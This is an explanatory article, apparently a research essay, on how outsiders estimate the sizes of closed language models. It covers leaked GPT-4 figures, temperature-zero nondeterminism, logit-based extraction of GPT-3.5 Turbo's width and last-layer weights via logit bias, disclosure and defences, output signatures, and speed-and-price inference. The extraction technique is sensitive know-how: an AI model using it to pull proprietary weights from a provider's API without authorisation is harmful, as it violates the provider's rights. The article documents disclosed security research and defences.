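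NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* also uses a "GPT 1.8T MoE model with 16 experts" as an example, working out how best to spread it across 64 chips. The article never mentions OpenAI or GPT-4, but its count of 16 experts matches the SemiAnalysis account and contradicts Hotz's.

Nvidia hasn't said where it got the numbers, and their value as evidence depends on the source. It may well have learned them while helping OpenAI use its chips. It could also have taken them from the internet, where they had been available for eight months, because it needed a realistic large model for its charts and its audience had heard of GPT-4. This second explanation is a little more plausible because a supplier has good reason not to reveal a customer's secrets. But Huang would have been in a position to know if the number was badly wrong, and he used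 it anyway. Nvidia's figures are therefore some evidence, though weaker than a second independent leak would be.

Huang also gave a figure for training compute. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* records it as "30 billion quadrillion" operations, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1.4 times the leaked total. In Chiang's notes, he gave a vaguer figure of "30 40 50 billion quadrillion", and the highest of those numbers is 2.3 times the leaked total.

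The match is less impressive given how Huang described the calculation. He multiplied the parameters by the training tokens and spoke of "several trillion" tokens. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters and six operations per parameter per token, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough for only 2.8 trillion tokens. With the leaked 13 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The speech doesn't show whether Huang had a sound compute figure and simplified the explanation for his audience, or did rough arithmetic for a dense model and happened to land close to the leak.

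### Varying answers at temperature zero

In August 2023 a blogger used the API's behaviour as a different kind of evidence that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. Users can set a language model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the token with the highest logit and so give the same answer to the same prompt, but GPT-4's answers varied.

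Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023) summarises the blogger's post of 4 August. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and in some MoE systems each expert can take only a limited number of tokens from a batch. If the limit is 100 and 130 tokens are assigned to an expert, 30 of them have to go to another expert or skip that step. The blogger argued that other customers' requests can therefore change which experts process a given token, and so change the answer. A dense model has no experts, so it lacks this source of variation. The blogger had also found GPT-4 to be substantially more variable than other OpenAI models, apart from some versions of GPT-3.5, and speculated that GPT-3.5 Turbo might be a mixture of experts too.

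The post was weak confirmation of the leak from the start. It came out almost a month after the SemiAnalysis article, took it as known that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, and offered that architecture as an explanation for the varying answers. To infer a mixture of experts from the varying answers, one would have to show that dense models don't vary in the same way.

A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *A question on determinism* had already offered a rival explanation, small rounding differences on graphics chips. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Differences like this can slightly change the logits. If the two leading tokens are almost tied,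 that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output then follows from different text.

In 2025 Thinking Machines, an AI company, argued that the order of addition changes between identical requests because the size of the batch changes. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, and a request joins a bigger batch when the service is busy, so the rounding changes with the traffic. The usual explanation had been that a chip does many things at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines argued that this is mostly wrong, because running a language model typically involves no additions whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Willison (2025), who had believed the usual explanation, quotes the main findings in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

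Thinking Machines called this the primary reason that "nearly all LLM inference endpoints are nondeterministic", in a passage that Willison quotes. (An endpoint is the address to which customers send their requests.) The explanation does not depend on a model having experts or on limits to how many tokens each expert can take, so it also applies to dense models.

The company also rewrote the relevant software so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a firm that sells AI coding tools, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers with the ordinary software, but all 1,000 answers matched with the new software. The model was apparently Qwen3-235B, which appears in the example request in Sarmah's summary of the work. Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts. If it was the test model, its router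 was still sending each token to a few of the experts when the variation disappeared, so routing alone can't have caused the variation.

None of this rules out the 2023 explanation for GPT-4. OpenAI may have limited how many tokens each expert could take, and the test on another company's model doesn't show how OpenAI's servers worked. The blogger's best evidence was that GPT-4 varied more than the other models, which Thinking Machines' finding doesn't directly explain. But GPT-4 could also have varied more because it had more uneven traffic, ran on more chips, or produced longer answers with more near-ties.

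An experiment could test whether answers vary at temperature zero because of batch size or because of competition between tokens. If answers changed only with the number of requests in the batch, the cause would be batch size. If they also changed when the number stayed the same but the other requests had different contents, the cause would be competition between tokens. Only the company running the servers can set up that test. For outsiders, variation at temperature zero is now very weak evidence about architecture, and it gives no information about the number or size of the experts.

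### No word from OpenAI

Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate "speculative", and applying the 31x margin for that grade to the leaked compute figure would give a range of about 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range looks too wide if the leak is genuine, because the parameter count, token count and hardware could all be somewhat off without changing the total by more than a factor of two or three. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the leak is genuine. The Nvidia figures make this more likely than it was in July 2023, at least for the total parameter count and the 16 experts. But the compute estimate depends on the figure of 13 trillion training tokens, which has no comparable support.

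OpenAI made no statement when Hotz's claim spread in June 2023. Windows Report noted that OpenAI had still neither confirmed nor denied the leaked architecture nine months later, after Huang's keynote. Epoch AI still uses GPT-4 as its example of an estimate from second-hand reporting on its methods page, which includes data from as late as May 2025, so OpenAI had apparently not published the training details by then.

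## GPT-3.5 Turbo: recovering a model's width from its API outputs

Outsiders have measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that ran the free version of ChatGPT and was cheaper than GPT-4. They used probabilities that OpenAI's API gave to any customer, and OpenAI told them their result was correct. Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of the leaked description of GPT-4 in this way.

Two teams found the method independently and published it in March 2024. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published their own estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

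### A model with six tokens and a width of two

A language model calculates its logits by multiplying its final list of numbers, the hidden vector, by a matrix with one row per token. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so for each prompt it calculates about 100,000 logits from a hidden vector of only a few thousand numbers.

A toy model shows why this reveals the width. It has six tokens, A to F, and a width of two, so each token's row and each prompt's hidden vector contain two numbers. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the first number in the token's row by the first number in the hidden vector, multiplies the second numbers together, and adds the two products.

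| Token | Row in the last layer | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| F | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An outsider who saw only the logits would notice that prompt 3's column is prompt 2's column minus prompt 1's, because the hidden vectors have the same relationship and the last layer preserves it. Any other prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because every list of two numbers is some mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Six logits could vary in six independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the width is two.

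The rank of the table is the number of independent columns it has. The rank cannot exceed the width, and with enough varied prompts the two will normally be equal. Too few prompts would not reveal the width, because two columns would look independent whether the width was two or six.

Real logits contain small rounding errors, which make an exact count unreliable. Suppose rounding changes prompt 3's logit for D from 5 to 5.1 and its logit for E from −3 to −3.1. The third column is then no longer an exact mixture of the first two, so the strict rank is three.

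Both teams solve this problem with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds perpendicular directions in a set of columns and measures how far the columns extend along each one. These measurements are called singular values. The toy table's singular values are 10.95, 6.32 and 0 without the rounding errors, and 10.99, 6.40 and 0.035 with them. Carlini and colleagues look for the largest ratio between neighbouring values. Here the first value is 1.7 times the second, but the second is about 180 times the third, so the answer is still two. More prompts would only add more tiny values.

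APIs normally return the logarithms of probabilities (log-probabilities) instead of logits. The model computes these by subtracting the same amount from every logit for a given prompt. For prompt 1 in the toy model that amount is about 5.2, so F's logit of 5 becomes −0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. Subtracting each column's average removes this shift, so the outsider gets the same result from log-probabilities as from logits.

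OpenAI's API also showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. However, customers could encourage or discourage certain words by setting a "logit bias", an amount added to the logits of chosen tokens. A customer could raise an unlikely token into the top five, read its log-probability and subtract the known bias. OpenAI still allowed customers to combine the two features in early 2024, and both teams used this method to reconstruct the missing numbers.

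### Trial runs on open-weight models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open-weight models with known widths. For five of them, including the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA at width 8,192, the estimate was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method estimated 757 when the true width is 768.

They traced the error to the model itself. At the default numerical precision, GPT-2 Small's hidden vectors span only 757 independent directions. At higher precision all 768 appear, but about a dozen are much weaker than the rest. In the toy model, the same thing would happen if every prompt produced a hidden vector close to a multiple of (1, 2), because the second singular value would be too small to distinguish from rounding error. So the method can underestimate a model's width when its hidden vectors barely extend in some directions, although an error of 11 in 768 hardly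 matters for estimating size.

The outputs can also reveal how a model normalises, or rescales, its hidden vectors just before the last layer. One common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the numbers in the vector, which removes one independent direction. Most models then add a learned constant that hides the loss. Subtracting the average output over all prompts cancels the constant, and the measured width falls by one. With RMSNorm, the main alternative, the width doesn't fall. Carlini and colleagues saw the drop in Ada and Babbage, which they expected because GPT-3 inherited most of its design from GPT-2. They couldn't apply the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had already deleted its data.

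### What the method found

These are the results for the five OpenAI models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last-layer matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

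OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Developers of closed models rarely say whether outside estimates are correct. But OpenAI asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths, so the public knows that the method worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but doesn't know the model's width.

The abstract's figure of "under $2,000" for recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's last-layer matrix is an estimate for the Instruct version. Recovering the chat version's matrix would have cost about four times as much. Finding the width costs much less because it requires logits for a number of tokens only slightly larger than the width, whereas the matrix has a row for every token in the vocabulary.

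Carlini and colleagues then extracted the whole matrix for Ada and Babbage. Ada's has 50,257 rows of 1,024 numbers, or about 51 million parameters, roughly a seventh of the model. They compared their copies with the real weights and found a typical error of 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. For comparison, randomly chosen weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on open-weight models.

The copies are accurate only "up to symmetries", which means that different matrices can produce identical outputs. In the toy model, token F has the row (1, 2), and with the hidden vector (1, 2) its logit is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. If we halve the first number in every token's row and double the first number in every hidden vector, F's row becomes (0.5, 2), the hidden vector becomes (2, 2), and the logit is still 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 5. Every other logit also stays the same for every prompt, so the API's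 outputs can't show which version the developer is using.

In general, if W is the matrix and h the hidden vector, then for any invertible matrix G:

**(W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h) = W × h**

The method recovers W × G, where G is an unknown matrix. For Ada, G has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, so about a million numbers remain undetermined out of 51 million. When Carlini and colleagues measured their error, they first solved for the G that brought the recovered matrix closest to the real one. The comparison is still a valid test, because adjusting a million numbers can't make 51 million match by chance.

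This doesn't affect the width, which is the same in every version. The method can't recover the layer below, because it relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and the earlier layers contain non-linear steps. Carlini and colleagues wrote that extending the method directly to the whole model was probably impossible.

### 4,096 or 4,608?

Finlayson and colleagues published a width estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, based on nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities they collected from version 0125 of the model in February 2024. The singular values dropped sharply somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, so the width appeared to be at most about 4,650. The team estimated that this kind of measurement costs less than $1,000.

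They nevertheless guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and 4,096 is 2¹². Faulty outputs would make the width look too large, because a column of wrong numbers isn't a mixture of the others and so counts as a new direction. For example, they noted that 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

The measurement is stronger evidence than the guess. An excess of 504 would mean that about one output in twelve was faulty. This is possible, since OpenAI's API returned slightly different probabilities for identical requests and the team had to correct for that. But many models have widths that aren't powers of two. The LLaMA family includes widths of 5,120 and 6,656, and babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. A width of 4,608, which is 36 × 128, would fall inside the measured range without any faulty outputs. The same team's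 paper the following year, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), used the upper limit of 4,650 as GPT-3.5 Turbo's width.

OpenAI's confirmation doesn't settle the question, because it applied to the numbers that Carlini and colleagues withheld, which came from two other versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues warned that the model's size might have changed over time.

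### From width to size

Using a width of 4,608 instead of 4,096 makes little difference to the parameter estimate. Parameters grow with the square of the width, so the larger figure would add 27%. The estimate depends far more on the number of layers and experts, which can't be determined from the width.

The next table applies the formula from the section on Ada and Davinci to a width of 4,096. It leaves out the embeddings, which would add roughly 0.4 billion parameters for each embedding matrix covering 100,000 tokens. The MoE models send each token through two experts per layer, each as large as the feed-forward network in the dense models.

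| Design at width 4,096 | Layers | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 24 | 4.8 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Dense | 32 | 6.4 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Dense | 96 | 19.3 billion | 19.3 billion |
| MoE, 8 experts per layer | 32 | 10.7 billion | 36.5 billion |
| MoE, 64 experts per layer | 32 | 10.7 billion | 277 billion |

The largest total is 57 times the smallest, and all five models would give the same answer to the width test.

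Finlayson and colleagues thought that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known language models with a width of 4,096 have about that many. The open-weight models LLaMA 7B, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Olmo 3 8B all have this width. They argued that any other count would make the model unusually narrow or wide for its size, which often hurts performance. The total number of parameters could be much higher, they added, if the model was a mixture of experts.

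Seven billion parameters is a reasonable guess if GPT-3.5 Turbo was a dense model. But OpenAI could have chosen a much deeper model without losing much performance, because Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape has only a weak effect on loss. The examples are also small dense models from other developers. If GPT-3.5 Turbo was an MoE model, even its active parameter count could easily have been well above 7 billion.

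### Microsoft's 20 billion

Another figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo was already circulating when the two teams published. *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), published on 26 October 2023, presented a small model for writing code and compared it with several larger ones. A table in the paper listed GPT-3.5 Turbo with 20 billion parameters. The researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so many readers assumed they had inside knowledge.

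The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* reported the number as a "leak", in quotation marks. It argued from this that OpenAI had presumably compressed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 into something far smaller, and that this showed how much more efficient large models could become.

Singh withdrew the preprint on 30 October. According to a note added two days later, the paper contained "inappropriately sourced conjecture" about ChatGPT's parameter count, and its authors had no direct knowledge of the figure and had relied entirely on an online article that they failed to cite. *Clearing up confusion*, a post on a developers' blog, says the link in the note led to a Forbes article from February 2023, before GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. If so, the article can't have been reporting that model's size. Microsoft's team still gave a talk on *CODEFUSION* (2023) later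 that year at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

The withdrawal removes the reason to believe the 20 billion figure but doesn't prove it wrong, and the width isn't enough to confirm or rule it out. At width 4,096, a dense model with 96 layers has 19.3 billion parameters, and so does a 32-layer MoE model with four experts per layer. Both claims could be true if GPT-3.5 Turbo has 20 billion parameters in total and about 7 billion active. Their compatibility isn't evidence for either, though, because the 20 billion figure has no known basis and the 7 billion figure is a guess from other models.

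### Disclosure and the changes to the APIs

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They had a working version in November, and in December they notified every company they knew to be vulnerable and several others that might be vulnerable to a variant. They waited 90 days before publishing, the usual period in computer security for letting a company fix a problem. Google changed its API first, to protect its PaLM 2 models, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

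Under its agreement with OpenAI, the team also got permission before testing each model, never extracted GPT-3.5 Turbo's last-layer matrix, and destroyed the data afterwards. Ada, Babbage and babbage-002 were being phased out by then, so publishing their widths seemed harmless.

Both companies defended against the method by limiting customers' ability to use logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. The method still works, because slower versions don't need log-probabilities, but it costs more. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the cost rose about tenfold. Finlayson and colleagues estimate a steeper rise for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, from about $500 to $16,000 for the data needed to reconstruct its range of possible outputs. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the method did not work on Claude.

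The two papers discuss several other defences, each with a drawback:

- Removing logit bias altogether would stop the method, but customers use it to control what a model writes. A list of banned tokens would keep part of that function.
- Adding random noise to the logits could hide the drop in singular values, at some cost to the model's usefulness.
- Limiting the number of biased requests per prompt would require the company to keep track of every customer's queries, including those from people with several accounts.
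- A different kind of last layer, with a non-linear step in it, would remove the limit on how the outputs can vary. But it would make the model less efficient or require training a new one.

The last defence that Carlini and colleagues describe would mislead outsiders instead of blocking them. A developer can widen the final matrix after training and fill the extra positions in each hidden vector with random numbers, scaled so that they barely affect the predictions. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small and made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. There is no sign that any company has used this trick, but because it is now public, a width measured today is slightly less trustworthy than one measured in February 2024.

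Finlayson and colleagues were less keen on defences and would have preferred companies to keep the access open. They argued that knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor copy it, and that the same measurements let customers check what they are paying for.

### Identifying a model by its outputs

The customer's check uses the same geometry as the width measurement. In the toy model, all the outputs lie in a two-dimensional plane inside a six-dimensional space. Another model with six tokens and a width of two would almost certainly have a different plane. The plane therefore identifies the model, and a single complete set of probabilities is usually enough to tell which of several known models produced it. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that this method can distinguish even successive checkpoints from one small model's training.

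A customer can use the signature to detect changes that the developer hasn't announced. If the probabilities change but the plane stays the same, the developer has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the plane changes too, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. The test could also expose a company that sells an open-weight model as its own, though the company could evade it by lightly retraining the model.

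However, anyone who has collected enough outputs to reconstruct the plane can invent new ones that lie in it. In 2025 the team proposed a signature that is harder to forge. Normalisation gives every hidden vector roughly the same length, so in a model of width two the vectors all lie on a circle. The last layer stretches and tilts this circle into an ellipse within the plane. The same happens in a real model, but the ellipse has thousands of dimensions. The team tested four open-weight models and found that each one's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to the others'.

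Carlini and colleagues showed that reconstructing the ellipse would also reveal more about the last layer, leaving only rotations and reflections undetermined. That is about half as many unknown numbers as before. But while finding the plane takes about as many outputs as the model's width, finding the ellipse takes about half the square of the width. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, those outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, which was still on sale, and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a model of width 8,192 at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, they would cost about $16 million, and fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years on the team's computer, by a rough extrapolation from small cases.

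Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a developer could deposit its ellipse with a trusted third party. If a user claimed that a model had produced a harmful answer and the developer denied it, the third party could check whether the answer's probabilities lay on the ellipse. One weakness is that someone could combine genuine sets of probabilities from different answers into a text the model never wrote.

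All these signatures need probabilities, which customers can now rarely get. In 2025 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to probabilities, for a handful of models and in an awkward form. Developers presumably restricted access to prevent parameter extraction and a related attack that reconstructs hidden prompts.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) examines what an API would leak if it gave only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. The order alone still carries a lot of information. Six tokens have 720 possible orders, but the toy model can produce at most 30 of them. As its hidden vector turns through a full circle, each of the 15 pairs of tokens changes places twice, so the order changes no more than 30 times. For a random model with seven tokens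 and a width of three, the team counted 352 achievable orders out of 5,040.

In tests on open-weight models, complete rankings of tokens by probability were enough to reconstruct the last layer approximately, though most researchers had assumed that this required the probabilities themselves. Hiding the probabilities but showing the full ranking is therefore not a safe way to protect this layer. A developer can prevent the reconstruction by cutting the ranking off after a sufficiently small number of tokens.

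A list short enough to protect the layer can still identify the model. The rankings are also very sensitive to changes in the weights. After one more training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, a small model could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings the team had recorded from it. Forging the signature means finding a different matrix that allows the same rankings. The team proved that no efficient method can do this in every case if a widely held assumption in computer science is true. Some cases could still be easier, but the team's own attempts with a 128-by-64 matrix generally failed once they had to match more than 50 rankings.

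One proposed use is to check leaked weights. If someone posted what they claimed were a closed model's weights, an outsider could take a few rankings from the official API and calculate whether the posted last layer could have produced them. If it couldn't, the weights would be fake or from a different version. A match would mean that whoever posted them had access to the real last layer.

The lists would have to be much longer than the five tokens that OpenAI's API used to show. The team needed the order of the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Olmo 3, one from before its final stages of training and one from after.

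## GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: inferring size from speed and price

Developers have restricted access to probabilities, but anyone can still time how fast a model generates text and look up its price. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used speed and price to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

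### How memory limits speed

A language model writes one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory, which sets a limit on the speed that one customer can get:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active parameters**

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read from memory per second. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, so the eight H100s in a standard server read 26.8 TB. At 100 tokens per second, they can read at most 268 gigabytes per token. That is 134 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 268 billion at 8 bits or 536 billion at 4 bits. Companies often store the parameters at lower precision to save memory and time, and outsiders usually don't know which one they use.

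Speed sets only an upper limit on a model's active parameters. A slow model may still be small, because the seller may have chosen a slower and cheaper way to run it. Real chips also fall short of their peak. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that they sustain 75% of it, which would lower the 268 GB to 201 GB.

The number of chips matters more. A seller can divide a model among many chips so that each has less to read, but the chips then spend longer exchanging results. Erdil's simplest formula for a dense model is:

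**time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√chips − 1) + bytes of parameters / (chips × bandwidth per chip)**

The first part is communication, with four exchanges per layer, and µs stands for microseconds. The second part is reading. For an imaginary model with 80 layers and 268 GB of parameters, the formula gives these times in milliseconds:

| H100 chips | Communication | Reading | Tokens per second |
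|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 90 |
| 40 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 185 |
| 160 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 126 |

The model runs fastest on about 40 chips, and adding more slows it down. But an outsider who measures 100 tokens per second doesn't know how many chips the seller uses. By the same formula, about 120 chips could run an 80-layer model with 1.5 TB of parameters at that speed, which is more than five times the largest size eight chips could handle. The formula assumes optimistic communication times, so the real figure would be lower.

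Speculative decoding loosens the limit further. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, reading its parameters only once. The procedure for accepting or rejecting drafts leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each one, a pass yields on average (1 − 0.8⁴) / (1 − 0.8), or about three tokens. Drafting takes some time, so the overall gain is smaller. Erdil calculates that the technique would double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. Companies probably use it, because one was serving Llama 3 70B faster for its price than Erdil's model allowed without speculative decoding, even with 8-bit parameters.

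### Many customers at once

A server normally handles requests in batches. Each time it reads the model's parameters, it uses them for every request in the batch. On an H100 with 16-bit parameters, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic until the batch reaches about 300 requests. If the prompts are short, a dense model can therefore serve 300 users at once, each at almost the speed a single user would get.

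An MoE model has to read more as the batch grows, because different requests need different experts. If each token uses one in every s experts, chosen at random, a batch of b requests needs on average:

**share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b**

The first section's imaginary model uses two of its eight experts per token, so s is 4. A single request uses a quarter of the experts, but eight requests processed together use about 90% of them. The limit on active parameters still holds, but speed on a busy server depends much more on total parameters than the limit suggests.

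### Price and the seller's margin

Batching also determines what a token costs to produce. Eight H100s at $2 an hour each cost $16 an hour. If they serve 50 customers at 100 tokens per second each, they produce 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.89. With ten customers at the same speed, a million tokens cost $4.44.

The price also includes a margin that outsiders don't know. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o in late 2024, and the chips used to generate them might have cost it $8 or $1. Competition limits the margin on open-weight models, which any company can host. Erdil found that a leading host apparently charged less than twice the chip rental cost for Llama 3 8B and 70B. OpenAI didn't face that kind of competition for GPT-4o.

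OpenAI's margins may have been much larger. Using the leaked SemiAnalysis architecture, Erdil calculates that GPT-4 would cost $4.53 per million tokens to run on H100s at 61 tokens per second. OpenAI was charging $60 for the original GPT-4, 13 times as much, though it may not have run the model that efficiently. If the calculation is roughly right, OpenAI could have sold a model as large as GPT-4 for $10 and still covered the cost of the chips. Price alone therefore can't show that GPT-4o was smaller, so the argument also depends on speed.

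### How Erdil reached 200 and 400 billion

These were the speeds and prices in December 2024, for short prompts:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o, November version | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil compared the models' speeds and prices with curves of speed against cost for GPT-4 and hypothetical scaled-down versions of it. To calculate the curves, Erdil assumed the use of H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory, at $3 per chip-hour. GPT-4o's speed of more than 100 tokens per second suggested a much smaller model than GPT-4. After allowing for a markup, Erdil put GPT-4o at around an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion total parameters, and warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

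The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weaker. Erdil thought a highly optimised setup might serve even GPT-4 at 60 tokens per second and break even at $15. He settled on a much smaller size for Claude, 400 billion parameters, because he assumed Anthropic charged a significant markup and because Claude slowed down little with prompts of 100,000 tokens. He called this a reasonable guess and gave no range. If Anthropic was selling close to cost, the same speed and price would fit a model nearly as large as GPT-4.

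Open-weight models made the small sizes more believable. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B both outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks, so a model no longer needed GPT-4's size to match its performance. Erdil calculated the curves from the properties of the chips rather than fitting them to open-weight models, and he used GPT-4 as the template, apparently with the leaked design. The estimate for GPT-4o would still hold if GPT-4's leaked size were wrong, because the template supplies only the proportions. But it would be too low if GPT-4o used a much smaller share of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 did.

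DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that came out later the same month, has such a design, with 671 billion total parameters and only 37 billion active. In his 2025 paper, Erdil calculates that H100s could serve it at 116 tokens per second for $1.10 per million tokens. That speed is within GPT-4o's range and the price is about a ninth of GPT-4o's, though DeepSeek-V3 is more than three times the size he had estimated for GPT-4o.

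Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates that GPT-4o likely has 100 to 400 billion total parameters and is most likely an MoE model. The DeepSeek-V3 calculation suggests that this range is too narrow. A later estimate based on memorised facts, a method covered in the section on GPT-5.5, puts GPT-4o at about 720 billion.

### Testing the method on models of known size

Erdil's 2025 paper also gives a rule of thumb that a dense model's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. A model four times as large runs at half the speed, rather than a quarter, because the seller can spread it over more chips. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. At their fastest, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest version's time gives predictions of 11 and 33 milliseconds for the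 larger two.

The square-root rule also works well on Llama 3. The fastest company using Nvidia chips served the 8-billion-parameter version at about 400 tokens per second and the 70-billion version at about 150. From the 8-billion version's size and these two speeds, the rule estimates that the larger model has 57 billion parameters, which is too low by a factor of 1.2. Assuming that speed is inversely proportional to size would give an estimate of 21 billion.

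Estimating size from speed with this rule requires squaring the ratio of the speeds, which magnifies any error in the measured speed. With Llama 3 8B as the reference, GPT-4o's range of 100 to 150 tokens per second corresponds to 57 to 128 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60 corresponds to about 360 billion. The result for Claude happens to be close to Erdil's guess, but it holds only if Claude was a dense model and Anthropic optimized for speed as much as the fastest Llama host did. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a short companion to the paper, describes such rules as "far from exact" and recommends them only for rough comparisons.

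The square-root rule doesn't extend to MoE models. Erdil's full model gives 61 tokens per second for both Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 when the seller picks the best balance of speed and cost, although GPT-4 has more than four times as many parameters, according to leaked figures. The costs differ, at $1.31 and $4.53 per million tokens respectively, but part of that gap comes from assuming 8-bit parameters for Llama and 16-bit for GPT-4. The best balance depends on how much extra customers will pay for speed, a value Erdil chose to match the market data.

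### The parameter counts in Microsoft's MEDEC paper

A paper from Microsoft and the University of Washington appeared to confirm the figure for GPT-4o about two weeks after Erdil's article. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested how well language models find and correct medical errors in clinical notes. They listed approximate sizes for most of the models:

| Model | Parameters in MEDEC | Earlier public figure |
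|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion | 8 × 220 billion, from Hotz |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 175 billion, OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | about 200 billion, from Erdil |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion | about 400 billion, from Erdil |
| o1-preview | 300 billion | – |
| o1-mini | 100 billion | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion | – |

Ben Abacha and colleagues wrote that the developers of several models had not disclosed their sizes, and that most of these counts were estimates, given as context for the results. Some commenters took the numbers for a leak because of Microsoft's ties to OpenAI. In a version dated 3 January 2025, Ben Abacha and colleagues added that they had taken the numbers only from public articles and could not vouch for them. A footnote lists five websites, starting with Thompson's. Thompson bases his own estimates on public evidence such as benchmark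 performance, companies' statements about their hardware, and the cost of running a model.

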